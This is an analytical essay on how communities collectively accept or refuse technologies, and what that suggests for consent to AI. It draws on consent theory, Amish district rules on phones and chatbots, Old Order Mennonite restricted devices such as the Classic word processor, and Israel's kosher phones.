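# How communities decide whether to accept a technology, and what that suggests for consent to AI

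## What it means for a community to consent to a technology

A community consents to a technology when its members decide together, through a procedure they treat as their own, whether to allow it into their shared life and on what terms. Most technologies spread without any such decision. People buy a device one at a time, or an agency changes its software, and the technology becomes normal before anyone has asked the group to decide. Some communities do make the decision together. Amish congregations rule on telephones and cars, the Navajo Nation halted genetic research among its people, and American city councils vote on police cameras. These are examples of technology gating, the practice of deciding whether, where and how people may use a technology before it becomes normal.

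Artificial intelligence (AI) is hard to keep out of a community. A person can refuse to use a chatbot and still have an employer, a hospital and a neighbor who use one.

### The limits of individual consent

The familiar model of consent comes from medicine. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement, so the patient can stop an operation whatever anyone else wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes this as veto power in the hands of a single non-expert. A veto suits surgery because the operation is performed on one person's body, and refusing it leaves other patients free to choose for themselves.

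Websites and apps copied the model. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, "notice and consent", in which a company tells users what it will do with their data and users click to accept. Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, consent has to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. But few people read the notices, many notices steer them towards "accept", and the number of notices wears people down. Better design might fix some of these problems, but it would not help when data concerns several people, as in a message thread, and only one of them clicks. A user's click also doesn't give consent for a visitor whom the user's smart home records, or cover an old post that a company later reuses to train a generative AI model (one that produces text or images).

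Viljoen argues in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* that individual consent falls short because data is collected to relate people to one another as populations. An insurer that knows how a thousand drivers brake can set a price for the next driver, who shared nothing. Giving people more control over their own records doesn't prevent this. With generative AI, even the person who clicks "agree" has little idea what they are permitting. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) points out that developers often cannot explain why a model produces a given output, and that nobody could list all the outputs in advance. It is therefore hard to see what "specific" and "informed" consent could mean.

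Robert Steel, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, argues in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* (2026) that if every person had a right to refuse every risk that others create, one refusal would stop a medical trial, and so would one later change of mind. Almost all research affects bystanders somehow, if only through traffic around the clinic, so almost all research would end. These individual vetoes would also conflict. Driving to work might very slightly endanger a pedestrian, while staying at home might very slightly endanger the neighbor downstairs, because the floor could give way. If both the pedestrian and the neighbor refuse, the driver has no permissible option. The community as a whole can still reasonably decide how people may drive and how sturdy floors must be, so a group can have the power to refuse a shared risk even though its members cannot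 each have that power separately.

### Collective consent, consultation, veto and exemption

Collective consent is agreement that a group gives or withholds through its own procedure and that binds its members. The procedure might be a vote, a decision by a council of elders or a congregation's assent. Free, prior and informed consent, a United Nations standard, applies the idea to Indigenous peoples. Kyi and colleagues propose a "consent assembly", a randomly selected panel that would hear from companies, regulators and privacy groups, deliberate, and then accept, refuse or set conditions for a purpose such as training generative models. So far the assembly is only a proposal. They model it on citizens' assemblies, which usually make recommendations that a government can reject.

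That last point separates consent from consultation, which means asking for a community's view without being bound by it. Under American rules for emergency research, where patients often cannot consent, researchers must consult the community and should consider what they hear, but Steel notes that they need not comply. In *What is the role and authority of gatekeepers in cluster randomized trials*, a study of medical trials that assign whole villages, schools or clinics to a treatment, Gallo, Weijer and colleagues (2012) distinguish consultation, which concerns how a study should run, from permission, which concerns whether it should run at all. A widely used scale of public participation, IAP2's *The spectrum of Public Engagement and Participation Planning* (2014), has five levels, from "inform" and "consult" up to "empower". Only at the top level does the organizer promise, "We will implement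 what you decide." On AI, governments have mostly worked at lower levels. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compared public consultations in the United States, Colombia and Australia, partly on whether each government gave evidence of using the replies, and its subtitle states that policymakers "are not really listening".

A collective procedure can include a veto, or several in sequence. *Valid Consent for Genomic Epidemiology in Developing Countries* describes malaria trials in Mali in which researchers treated the community's agreement as the first phase of consent. Such a stepwise process works only if every social unit the researchers consult can say no. The community can block a trial but cannot consent on behalf of its members; its agreement only allows researchers to ask them individually.

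*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of turning many people's preferences into one decision, to study how large a minority must be to block what the rest want. Each person ranks the options and marks which ones are acceptable. The procedure then returns the options that have society's consent, which may be all of them or none. An option can fail because too few people support it (the threshold might be 40 percent or 90), because a clearly better option exists, or because it burdens a minority disproportionately. Under the paper's rule for the last case, a coalition of *s* people in a community of *n* can block an option if none of them finds it acceptable and they all prefer more than a share 1 − *s*/*n* of the options to it.

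Suppose a village of 100 has four options for a new machine: keep it out, allow one shared machine in a public place, allow it at work, or allow it everywhere. If 26 villagers all rank "everywhere" last and find it unacceptable, they can block it, because they prefer 75 percent of the options to it, which is more than 1 − 0.26, or 74 percent. If the only options are "yes" and "no", the objectors prefer one option out of two, or 50 percent, so they need 51 people to block a "yes". Under this rule, a minority has no protection in a yes-or-no vote but gains some when the community adds intermediate options. Dong and colleagues also offer a variant in which an option becomes harder to block as more people approve of it.

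An exemption allows a person or group not to follow a rule, or not to use a system, that still applies to everyone else. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) recounts a dispute among lawyers over whether Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions that machines make without human involvement, gives each person a right to object or prohibits such decisions in general. A right to object works like an exemption, because the system continues for everyone else. It protects only people who know about it and claim it, while a prohibition also protects people who have never heard of it.

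Steel objects to much of this because communities in a democracy already make their common decisions through elected government, so a researcher who obeys the law already has the community's permission. Steel makes an exception where a state has so plainly failed a group that it cannot speak for them, but wants the exception kept narrow, because otherwise the same complaint would also void zoning, taxation and food safety rules. The objection seems right where a legislature has considered a practice and made rules for it. It is less convincing for a technology that arrived before any law about it, since the only permission is the law's silence. Steel does accept that a state may require direct engagement with the communities concerned.

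A government can also stop communities from deciding through preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides or forbids rules made by a lower one. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a proposal in the US Congress that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft from September 2026 would also override state AI laws.

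### Five channels by which AI reaches a community

The most visible way a community consents to a technology is through its members' own use. *Towards Designing for Resilience* (2026) describes BizChat, an AI tool for writing business plans that a small business center in the United States offered its clients. The researchers behind BizChat let users decline to share their data with the study and keep full use of the tool, and 18 of the 48 users declined. Individual consent works here because the choice mostly concerns the person who makes it.

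AI also draws on data taken from a community, whether or not its members use the result. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) interviewed people whose online posts and volunteer work had been used to train AI. One of them saw two choices, to leave the online community or to put up with the use of the data. Exit is a member's ability to leave a community, together with what they would lose by leaving, which for this person was the community itself.

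A third way a technology can enter a community is through public and essential services. Since January 2026, patients in six American states have needed advance approval for more than a dozen procedures under Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and disabled people. In this pilot, called WISeR, private companies review the requests, and the government invited them to use AI. A human clinician must review each denial. Neither patients nor doctors can opt out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model*; a doctor may skip the advance request, but the claim then goes through a detailed review. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* cites a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, in which procedures that used to take about two weeks in total were waiting four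 to eight weeks for approval alone.

AI also affects communities through its data centers, large buildings full of computers that need land, electricity and often water for cooling. People who live beside one get the noise and the new power lines whether or not they use AI. Some local governments have responded with a moratorium, a temporary halt on new data centers while they write rules.

The last channel is AI's effect on society as a whole, through jobs, the information people rely on, security, and the risk of catastrophe. The Senate draft that Stan describes would let the federal government block unsafe models. A town could ban such a model within its limits and gain little, because a cyberattack carried out with the model elsewhere could still shut down the town's hospital. Spillover is a technology's effect on people who did not adopt it. All five channels can involve spillover, but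 it makes up nearly all of this one.

### Questions to put to each case

Communities that gate technologies differ in size, legal standing and belief. Eight questions make their practices comparable.

1. Who decides? Gallo and colleagues hold that a leader may give permission for a group only if the people affected are broadly satisfied with that leader's authority and it extends to the decision at hand. Often nobody records who the decider was. In a sample of 300 published trials, only 69 clearly identified one, though 95 percent of the 181 authors who answered a survey said that their trial had one. The edge of the group is just as uncertain. Steel's example is a French trial of an antibiotic to prevent sexually transmitted infections in gay men. If gay men in general deserve a say because the results will affect them, so does everyone else whom resistant bacteria might reach.

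2. What does the community gate? It may restrict owning a device, using it in certain places, connecting it to a network, or putting up a building. Consent assemblies would decide by purpose, because a separate assembly for every company would be unworkable.

3. What happens if nobody decides? Somebody's default takes effect. In Europe, website owners can reserve their rights against AI training, usually with a line in a small file that web crawlers read. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) checked who had actually set these signals. On its Czech and Slovak lists of sites, the default of one dominant platform accounted for about three quarters of the opt-outs. They look like the refusals of many separate owners, and they come from one company's setting.

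4. Who must prove their case? In a consent assembly the company would have to submit a request that explains the data processing, the reasons for it and its possible impact. California's privacy law mostly puts the work on the other side, with collection going ahead until the user objects. Standards for risk to bystanders vary as widely. Steel cites an ethics report on trials that would deliberately infect volunteers with Zika, which accepted risks to third parties only if researchers could bring them close to zero. US regulations set no specific limit.

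5. How does the community enforce its decision? Do Not Track, a browser signal that declined online tracking, failed partly because nothing compelled websites to honor it. An Amish district's Ordnung, its mostly unwritten church rules, relies on church discipline. A city can refuse a permit.

6. How can the community reverse it? *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that the consent of the governed is a continuing process which includes the power to revoke. That power can be hard to use once a program is running. CMS, the agency in charge of Medicare, has scheduled WISeR to run until the end of 2031, and in July 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 46 against even taking up a resolution to repeal it.

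7. What can dissenters do? Some members will want what the community has refused, and others will refuse what it has accepted. When a trial treats a village's water supply, Gallo and colleagues observe, a villager has no meaningful way to refuse while remaining in the village. Exit may then be the only form of dissent left, and its price matters a good deal. Kyi and colleagues would let historically marginalized groups reach collective decisions of their own, which helps a dissenting group more than a lone dissenter.

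8. Does refusal work when neighbors adopt? *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) applies threshold models of adoption to AI. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. Imagine ten farmers. The first buys a new machine unprompted, the second buys once one neighbor has it, the third once two do, and so on up the line. All ten end up with the machine, although nine would never have started. If the second farmer instead waits for two neighbors, adoption stops at one. A small group's refusal can therefore halt a whole chain, or make no difference at all, depending on where in the chain its members stand. Even a refusal that holds inside the group may not keep the effects out, if the neighbors' machines lower the price of everyone's grain.

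## How Amish church districts decide

The Amish have gone without cars and televisions for generations while living among neighbors who own both. They are Anabaptist Christians, who ask for baptism when they are old enough to choose it. Their churches go back to a group that Jakob Ammann led in Switzerland and Alsace in the 1690s. The historian Steven Nolt, in *You hold the whole world in your hand* (2015), puts their number at more than 300,000, in 31 American states and eastern Canada.

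Each Amish church district, made up of roughly 16 to 20 households, sets its own rules about technology. No national headquarters sets them. Nolt counted nearly 2,200 districts in 2015. By 2026 there were about 2,600, according to Erik German's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), a report for New York Magazine.

### From trial to rule

A new device usually enters a district when somebody starts using it. Other members talk about it, compare it with things the church already permits, and ask whether it is practical. They also pay attention to what neighboring districts think, because the Amish want to remain "in fellowship" with them. Nolt thinks this wish gives the Amish some of the stability that other churches get from central offices and professional staff.

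Twice a year, before communion, members formally review the Ordnung, the district's mostly unwritten rules on what they may own, what they may use and where they may use it. Every baptized man and woman has an equal vote. The district's leaders, typically a bishop, two associate ministers and a deacon, are all men, and Nolt says a bishop cannot decide for the church. But the bishop manages the agenda of the members' meeting, so he can hold up approval of something new by delaying the discussion, or let it spread by never raising it.

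Umble (2003), in *Sinful Network or Divine Service*, a history of the telephone in Amish country, describes the outcome as a consensus. Leaders and members discuss a new question, and as agreement develops they add the position to the Ordnung. The vote probably settles less than it might seem to, since in a group of twenty households most people will know what the others think long before they vote.

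The burden of proof is on whoever wants a change. But the review before communion mostly reaffirms old custom, which leaves members a lot of room on questions that custom doesn't cover. Nolt gives the example of a district that reaffirms its ban on telephones in the home without specifying how far from the home a telephone must be. One family might put it at the end of the lane and another in a shop beside the house. Such experiments can run for months or years before the church either gets used to them or asks the people involved to pull back. So something the church refused long ago stays forbidden until members agree otherwise, while a device without any precedent in effect gets an informal trial period.

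The importance of procedure is easiest to see where two churches share a history. In *Technological Prudence* (2011), the writer Kevin Miller compares himself with his third cousin Nathan Yoder, a farmer near Grantsville, Maryland, who belongs to the Old Order, the traditional majority of the Amish. Their great-grandmothers were sisters who took different sides when the congregation split in 1895. Members of Miller's church now buy cell phones without consulting anyone, while members of Yoder's ask the church first. A young woman from Yoder's community told Miller that everything there goes through "the voice of the church".

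### Owning, using and the distance from home

All Amish rule out a few technologies, including television. For most others they look for a limit, mainly because they worry that a device will make each person self-reliant and less in need of other people. This is why they distinguish between owning and using a technology, which outsiders often take for hypocrisy. A man may ride in a non-Amish driver's car but may not own one. A shopkeeper may rent a building with electric lights but may not install them at home. Yoder hires a neighbor with a van when his family visits relatives in other states. In each case, on Nolt's reading, the person gives up control and stays indebted to someone else.

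The same reasoning covers business partnerships. If non-Amish partners hold 51 percent of a company, it may operate well outside the Ordnung, because the Amish partner has given up control. The principle seems weaker here than with the hired van, since a partner with 49 percent still has a large stake in a firm that uses forbidden equipment.

The Amish have a different worry about electricity from the public grid, though they don't consider electricity itself wrong. Once there is a socket in every room, a household can plug in anything, so it has in effect already accepted new devices. Amish families therefore decide first whether they want a particular appliance and then how to power it, for example with batteries for a clock or propane for a refrigerator.

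Rules also loosen with distance from the places where children grow up. Schools have the strictest rules, and most contain little more than a clock, a heating stove and a hand pump for water. Next come homes, where the district also holds its Sunday worship, weddings and funerals. Barns and shops have more equipment, and distant construction sites have the most. A church might forbid a woodworker to use power tools in a shop at home but let a contractor use many while building houses for outsiders.

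### The telephone in Lancaster County

In the early 1900s, telephone companies competed hard for farmers in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania. Umble counts fourteen companies founded there between 1898 and 1912. Some farmers didn't wait for a company and ran their own lines from fence post to fence post, in places using the middle strand of a barbed-wire fence. Four to six neighbors shared each of these lines, so any of them could pick up a receiver and listen to the others' calls.

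Some Amish families installed telephones at home, and by Miller's account, no Old Order congregation formally objected for about a decade. Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone* quotes an Old Order man's account, one of the few written, of the quarrel that changed this. Two women were talking on the line about a third, who had picked up her receiver and heard them. The dispute came before the church, and "the Bishops and ministers made out" that if people were going to use telephones in this way, they had better not have them.

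Some members gave up their telephones and others refused. The church divided in 1910 and lost a fifth of its membership. Those who left became known as the Beachy Amish and have since adopted the tractor, electricity and the car. The telephone's role in the division is uncertain. An Old Order man supposed that there were other issues too, and the Beachy Amish put more weight on their unwillingness to shun people whom the church had expelled.

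It is also uncertain who made the decision. Nolt writes that the households disconnected their telephones collectively, after a series of conflicts over gossip, because the church had concluded that a telephone removes gesture, dress and silence from conversation. In the Old Order man's version, the bishops and ministers decided, and the members then obeyed or left. Both versions could be true if the leaders proposed the rule and most members agreed. But there is little record of how the decision was made, even though this is the best-known example of the Amish choosing together.

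After the ban, families still saw that a telephone was sometimes useful, so they put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes and along fence rows. By 1950, Miller reports, most Old Order districts let members own a telephone if several families shared it and it stood away from the house. A young man in Yoder's community explained to Miller, "If you walk a quarter mile, you don't use it as much." The distance limited use without anyone having to supervise the calls. Over time, business owners moved telephones closer to their shops, although some kept limits that few competitors would accept. Nolt found advertisements that gave the best time to call as 6:30 to 7:00 in the morning, when the owner would be standing beside an outdoor phone.

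### The cell phone

Amish building contractors began to use cell phones in the early 1990s, when they were working in new housing developments that had no telephone lines yet. A cell phone seemed close enough to what their churches already allowed, and one Amish man described it to Nolt as "okay 2.0". During and after the recession of 2009, competition for customers increased, and more Amish businesspeople argued that they could not earn a living without a phone.

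By then phones had acquired texting, cameras and, especially after 2007, fast internet access. Some members had already complained that people brought cell phones into the house in their pockets in the evening, whatever the rule about telephones at home. Internet access made this much more serious, because the Amish already associated the internet with television, film and video games and had a settled taboo against it. Supporters still argued from precedent, saying that cell phones were business tools, that people used them away from home, and that several subcontractors could share one. Critics replied that these similarities were superficial and that a phone with internet access was a different thing.

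Nolt reports a 2014 talk that puts the critics' argument well. Amish parents in the Lancaster settlement knew that many of their teenagers had cell phones, and a good number of the parents had them too. They asked a businessman who had given his up to speak to the young people. He listed the expected dangers, including pornography, and then argued that individuals cannot make consistently good choices alone and that a private device cuts them off from the judgment of others. The procedure for deciding about technology depends on members seeing what other members do, because they can hardly discuss a use that nobody else sees.

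Some districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania reached a compromise in which members replaced their cell phones with wireless home phones. The phone is a box that receives calls over the airwaves and connects to an ordinary cordless handset. Nolt calls the technology VoIP (Voice over Internet Protocol). A builder can run the box from a battery and take it to a job site, but it offers no texting, video or data plan, and it is too big to hide. The drawback is that a conventional phone is now easier to bring into the house, but the compromise let the districts accept the telephone without also accepting the internet.

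Other districts decided differently. The Maryland districts that Miller knows best forbid cell phones altogether. In northern Indiana some of the more progressive districts allow them for business, and around the tourist town of Shipshewana they have been common for years. Swartzentruber Amish in upstate New York, who are among the strictest, won't speak into any telephone and ask non-Amish neighbors to make calls for them.

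### What members do with the rules

During three years of fieldwork among the Amish of Indiana, which began in 2012, Lindsay Ems repeatedly met people who owned a cell phone although their church had a rule against it. One was a minister, a 57-year-old entrepreneur with a smartphone and a Facebook account. *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Ems's account of the fieldwork, describes interviews with about 30 "thought leaders". A 2023 review of *Virtually Amish*, Ems's book on the research, gives the number as 35 businesspeople, many of them also church leaders.

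Ems found three informal mechanisms that work alongside the Ordnung. The first is teaching the proper use of a technology. Ministers and bishops talk with members in public and in private, learning what they think and influencing it. Parents explain the reasons for the rules to children entering adolescence. The second is using old arrangements to guide new ones. For example, many Amish businesses already paid outsiders for transport, accounting and printing, and Ems notes in a conference paper, also titled *Virtually Amish* (2021), that paying an outsider to handle the internet fits the same pattern. The third is treating proper use as a sign of belonging, so that how a person uses a phone shows which community they belong to. Some settlements also alter the devices, as with the black-box phone, a deliberately bulky mobile phone for construction crews.

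Ems doesn't regard the hidden or half-hidden phones as cheating, because she reads the Ordnung as a general direction that members adapt through long conversation with family and church. The minister with the smartphone defended his own use by the three C's of conviction, confession and contrition, which mean modeling good behavior, asking others to hold him accountable and owning up to mistakes. He may well see it that way, but Ems interviewed mostly business and religious leaders, who had stronger commercial reasons than other members to want a phone and were more likely to be forgiven for having one. An ordinary member who broke the same rule might have described it differently.

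Anabaptist Historians' *Digital Mennonites* cites a survey by Rivka Neriya-Ben Shahar of forty Old Order Amish women in Lancaster County that gives a very different impression. None had a smartphone, and only 8 percent, about three women, had ever browsed the internet. The survey covered a different settlement from Ems's study and asked different questions, so the two don't contradict each other, but they suggest that the flexible Amish in the business interviews are only part of the church. Not everyone who uses the new tools is at ease with them, either. Anabaptist World's *Tech-savvy Amish* quotes an Amish man who regularly texts a distant friend, wishes he did it less, and expects texting to be "the end of Amish life".

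### ChatGPT by flip phone

Holmes County, Ohio, has a higher concentration of Amish people than any other American county. German visited an extended family there, the Wengerds, several of whom use generative AI at work. Daniel Wengerd, a minister, had used a chatbot to help write his wife a Valentine. He took part in his congregation's decisions to forbid smartphones and social media and to allow flip phones, e-bikes, solar power and an internet connection with a religious filter.

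Most of the uses are more routine, such as emails, contracts and spreadsheets. *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*, Dupré's Futurism article summarizing German's report, notes that nobody German spoke with had a smartphone and that they used digital technology almost entirely at work. Ian Wengerd, who runs a metal-fabrication company with about 30 staff that takes on state and federal jobs, told German that with only a fax machine and voicemail, "I'd have to shut my doors." The contractors who wanted cell phones after 2009 had made a similar argument. A district can still refuse a tool, but when its members compete with outsiders who have it, how much the refusal hurts their businesses depends largely on those outsiders.

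Few Amish people seem to have gone this far. Marcus Yoder, a historian at the Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center, estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County are online and that fewer than 10 percent of those have tried generative AI. *1-800-CHATGPT*, a post on the website Amish America, applies these shares to the whole settlement of around 40,000 people, which would mean fewer than 2,000 users, or less than 5 percent of the settlement. This is one man's estimate, applied to an area somewhat larger than the county he was describing. The post adds that it may not account for young people, some of whom have easier access to smartphones than their parents do.

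The estimate would also leave out anyone who reached a chatbot without the internet, as at least one person has. Lewis Wengerd, 21, works for a concrete contractor who asked him to research an excavating machine. He had no computer at hand, and his church bans smartphones, so he used his flip phone to call 1-800-ChatGPT, where OpenAI's chatbot answers questions aloud. An Amish reader commented under the post that she had never heard of such a thing.

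His church's rule applied to devices. A ban on smartphones also keeps out browsers, cameras and video because they come with the phone. But a chatbot runs on computers somewhere else, and the caller needs only a voice line, which the church had already approved. The districts that swapped cell phones for home phones had taken care to accept the telephone without the internet, but a chatbot brings back much of what the internet offers over that same telephone.

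The call is also hard for other members to notice. From across a yard, a man asking ChatGPT about excavators looks and sounds much like a man asking a dealer. A district could rule on purposes instead of devices, for example by allowing questions about machinery and forbidding personal advice, but it would then depend on members to report their own calls. Some of the old restraint survives. A voice line shows no pictures, and John Wengerd, a 19-year-old cousin, told German that he can't lie in bed asking the chatbot things because it isn't within reach when he is vulnerable. He is protected by the separation of work and home, which his community established long before chatbots existed.

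### Whether members consent

Few groups give collective consent as clearly as Amish districts, but it is less certain that each member agrees freely. People who join the church make a lifelong vow to obey the congregation and keep its Ordnung, and Umble notes that the church reminds them of the possible consequences of breaking it. The church can excommunicate those who do, and other members will then shun them. Ems, who is generally admiring, writes that shunning "can be devastating" and that Amish children get relatively little formal education. Someone who leaves may therefore lose much of their family life and have few qualifications for life outside the community.

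Leaving was probably easier for the people who kept their telephones in 1910 than it is for a single member who wants a smartphone today, because a fifth of the church left together and had a congregation to go to. The single member has no such group, although a more permissive district may exist nearby.

The leaders are men, and in Holmes County some women have begun to object publicly to how they lead. The Associated Press reporter Peter Smith describes their campaign in *As multiple sex abuse cases hit Amish country, women urge leaders to protect victims* (2026). At a meeting in Millersburg in November 2026, Katie Troyer told more than 100 fellow Amish that victims who come forward are often "victimized more" by church leadership. That September, the sheriff's office in neighboring Wayne County arrested a bishop for allegedly failing to report suspected child abuse, and a prosecutor is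 still reviewing the case. In another Ohio county, two girls told a court that their Amish community had rejected them for telling the truth about the man who molested them. A prosecutor in Lancaster County said that some victims took back their accusations after members of a plain community stared them down at a hearing.

A woman who risks rejection for reporting a crime may also hesitate to oppose her bishop on a smaller matter, such as e-bikes, because the vote takes place in the same congregation. Her formally equal vote would then overstate her influence. This evidence is not about technology, however, and does not show that women cannot vote as they like on it. The Amish also value shared telephones because other people can see and hear who uses them, which is a serious drawback for someone who needs to call for help in secret.

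Amish leaders dispute part of the criticism. Mark Hochstetler belongs to the Restoration Team, which the settlement created in 2016 to respond to abuse. He told Smith that the community was able to deal with the problem once it admitted the problem existed. The team often arranges for a victim to see a licensed counselor, who must report abuse under Ohio law. Hochstetler opposes requiring the team itself to call the police every time, because he thinks people would stop coming to it for help.

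The better argument that this system involves consent starts with baptism. The Amish do not hold children accountable to the church until they ask for baptism, usually between the ages of 17 and 21. In some communities, teenagers own things that the church forbids their parents, and they give them up when they join. A young person who gives up a smartphone after three years knows what they are refusing. Most people know less about what they are agreeing to when they click "agree" on a website. New members also learn the Ordnung before they promise to follow it. Women and men then vote on it twice a year, and Nolt has anecdotal evidence that women's opinions have sometimes been decisive.

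This is a good answer to the charge that leaders simply impose the rules, but only a partial answer to the complaint about exit. A person who never joins has broken no vow, but someone who joins at 18 and has second thoughts at 30 faces the full penalty. The district can change its telephone rule at any review, while a member who wants a change can only argue and vote for it. If the others disagree, the member must accept the rule, break it quietly or leave.

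## Old Order Mennonites and devices with features removed

The Amish districts that swapped cell phones for wireless home phones could still make calls, but without having the internet on their phones. Old Order Mennonites, who share the Amish people's Anabaptist roots and often live beside them, have similarly limited what their tractors and computers can do. Haredi Jews, who follow a strict form of Orthodox Judaism, have done the same with phones and are now trying it with AI.

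### One rule for 49 congregations

The Groffdale Conference is the largest group of horse-and-buggy Mennonites in the United States. In *Horse-and-Buggy Mennonites*, Kraybill and Hurd (2006) put it at about 8,000 baptized members in 49 congregations across nine states. Each Amish district writes its own Ordnung, but the ordained leaders of all the Groffdale congregations meet in Lancaster County twice a year and agree on common regulations. Practice is so uniform that members in Lancaster remark on differences as small as the clocks in Indiana's churchhouses.

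Congregations that belong to a conference don't have to argue every question alone, but a local majority has less weight. In the early 1890s the Weaverland congregation, then part of the larger Lancaster Conference, voted 154 to 37 to close a Sunday school, which traditionalists saw as a Protestant import. Their bishop, Jonas Martin, agreed with the majority. At the ministers' conference of October 1893, the other bishops gave him ten minutes to confess his error, and when he refused, they revoked his ministry. He left with several hundred followers, who became the Old Order.

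Martin's new conference was more tolerant of the telephone. In 1907 its leaders resolved that the church opposed telephones but would "bear in love with those who had it". Lay members could keep theirs, but ministers could not install one, and a candidate had to remove his before ordination. Martin opposed the car until he died in 1925. His successor accepted it, and in 1927 about half the church, roughly 500 people, left to keep the horse and buggy and founded the Groffdale Conference. The two churches still share five churchhouses on alternate Sundays, and people who leave the Groffdale Conference often join the car-driving church, so leaving is probably easier for them than for an Amish member whom everyone shuns.

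Groffdale members have electricity and telephones at home. Their farmers also own tractors, but the wheels must be steel. A steel-wheeled tractor can pull a plow, but it is slow and jarring on pavement, so nobody is likely to use it as a car, and the church doesn't have to watch where each farmer drives. Old Order Mennonites in Ontario, whose ministers preach in Groffdale churches, allow rubber tires, so even closely related churches disagree about whether this limit is necessary. The rule also affects outsiders, because steel wheels damage paved roads, which led to a court case in Iowa.

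### The Classic Word Processor

When Kraybill and Hurd wrote, the Groffdale Conference accepted fax machines but not computers. Allen Hoover, an Old Order Mennonite who rebuilds woodworking machinery near Ephrata, Pennsylvania, had recently begun selling a machine between the two, which he calls the Classic. *This Plain businessman started a computer service for the Amish*, a Philadelphia Inquirer interview with Hoover, dates the machine to 2004, and Ems dates it to 2005. Hoover sells it to plain communities, meaning the Amish, Old Order Mennonites and similar groups that limit dress and technology by church rule.

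The Classic has no internet, email, fax, games or music. Hoover started from open-source programs, which anyone may alter, and worked with programmers to remove features from them. Farm Show reports that they even took out the address book because it links to email. Buyers cannot add programs, so the factory installs the software for more than 600 printers in advance to make it easier to connect a new one.

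The computer still has a word processor, a spreadsheet, drawing and design programs, and an accounting system that handles inventory and invoices. Hoover has upgraded it over the years, and it is now much faster but still doesn't connect to anything. It runs on Linux, a free operating system, and he has replaced its original office software, OpenOffice, with the more powerful LibreOffice.

Hoover also wanted every unit to be exactly alike. He told the newspaper that fifty home computers would be fifty different systems, and that his children would find uses for his computer that he had no idea of. A church can inspect one Classic and know what all of them can do, but it would have to keep inspecting ordinary computers because each new program could change what a computer can do.

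He guesses that he sells 400 machines a year, originally at $800 each, and that a few thousand are in use. At a trade show for plain businesses, people lined up to see the first ones. But he had planned the machine with interested businesspeople and "never asked the church for permission", which he now thinks was probably a mistake. Some communities banned it because it was too close to a computer, a reaction he says he understands perfectly. More often, a community accepted the Classic but grew dissatisfied that nobody could add programs, so it built its own version and gradually began using the internet.

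That drift supports the decision of the communities that rejected the Classic, since they had feared it would happen, but it doesn't prove that the Classic was the cause. Hoover made the machine because plain people were finding it harder to run small businesses without a computer, and the alternative was factory work among outsiders. Communities under that pressure might have gone online without his machine, perhaps sooner.

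### Public calls and slow email

The black-box phone is a landline phone with a box that connects it to the cellular network and draws power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. In one Amish settlement that Ems studied, about 100 construction crews left for work each day and needed to make calls, but several ministers wanted members to give up their cell phones. The ministers worried that private texting could lead to affairs and that smartphones gave access to pornography. The substitute was the black-box phone, which the crew shares. Nobody can text on it, and everyone nearby hears the conversation.

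Another design limits speed. Ems met a furniture maker, Daniel, whose customers had moved their ordering online. He signed up for PcFreeMail, a service that lets people exchange email through a fax machine or a word processor, and now his orders arrive on paper in his office. Ems thinks the slowness is deliberate. Daniel's customers send ordinary emails and don't need to know about his church's rules. A business that depends on outsiders can probably keep a limit like this longer than a limit that inconveniences them.

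### The kosher phone

Hoover had to build his own machine, but Haredi rabbis in Israel could bargain with the phone companies. According to The Times of Israel's *‘Kosher’ phone freedom policy changes are hard to swallow for ultra-Orthodox rabbis*, they first banned the internet, then allowed filtered internet on home computers as people came to need it for work, but would not accept smartphones. Their Rabbinical Committee for Communications and Israel's three major carriers created a "kosher" phone that blocks messaging, video, radio and the internet, and gave it a separate range of numbers. The Jerusalem Post's *Series of controversial laws pass in legislative blitz ahead of summer recess* (2024) reported that about 600,000 people were under this arrangement.

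The separate numbers let the community enforce the rule, because anyone who knows a person's number can tell what kind of phone it belongs to. *Do mobile phone numbers have politics?*, by Ashuri, Shacham and Vidmann, describes a system that identifies members with unauthorized phones by tracking their numbers. The committee also decides which numbers a kosher phone can call. The Jerusalem Post reported that the Israeli Reform Movement and several LGBTQ+ organizations petitioned the High Court because the committee was blocking calls to LGBTQ+ hotlines.

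In 2021 the communications ministry introduced a reform intended to make the committee's decisions transparent and abolish the digits that identify a kosher number (Black 2022, *Haredi Society and the Internet*). Any user over 18 could switch to a smartphone and keep the same number (The Times of Israel, *Despite Haredi ire, minister OKs full number mobility on kosher phone lines*). Israel National News reported that subscribers could also stay on their existing package, though it was unclear which blocked numbers would remain blocked. The High Court then postponed the reform by several months. JPPI's *High Court Snuffs Out Hope for Tech-Savvy Haredim*, a commentary hostile to the committee, said the delay had effectively ended the reform.

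In July 2024, Israel's parliament, the Knesset, passed a law that protects the separate number range for kosher phones and prevents people from moving a kosher number to another kind of phone. Haredi politicians argued that members had the right to choose whether to join such an arrangement. Opponents replied that the law gave the committee leverage over people who did not join, and officials from the finance and communications ministries and the competition authority warned of monopoly and higher prices.

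The politicians have a point, since many Haredim do want a restricted phone, but the ministry's reform would have let them keep one. It would also have stopped other people from seeing who had given theirs up, which the community relied on for enforcement. The 2024 law therefore protects the choice, but it also makes the choice public and penalizes people who change it by making them lose their number.

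Israeli politicians have agreed more easily on adapting public services to the phone. The Yeshiva World's *Knesset Advances Bill Requiring Government Provide Voice Messages* reports that the Knesset voted 72–0, in a first vote, for a bill that would require public bodies, including the tax authority, to send recorded voice messages to people whose phones cannot receive texts.

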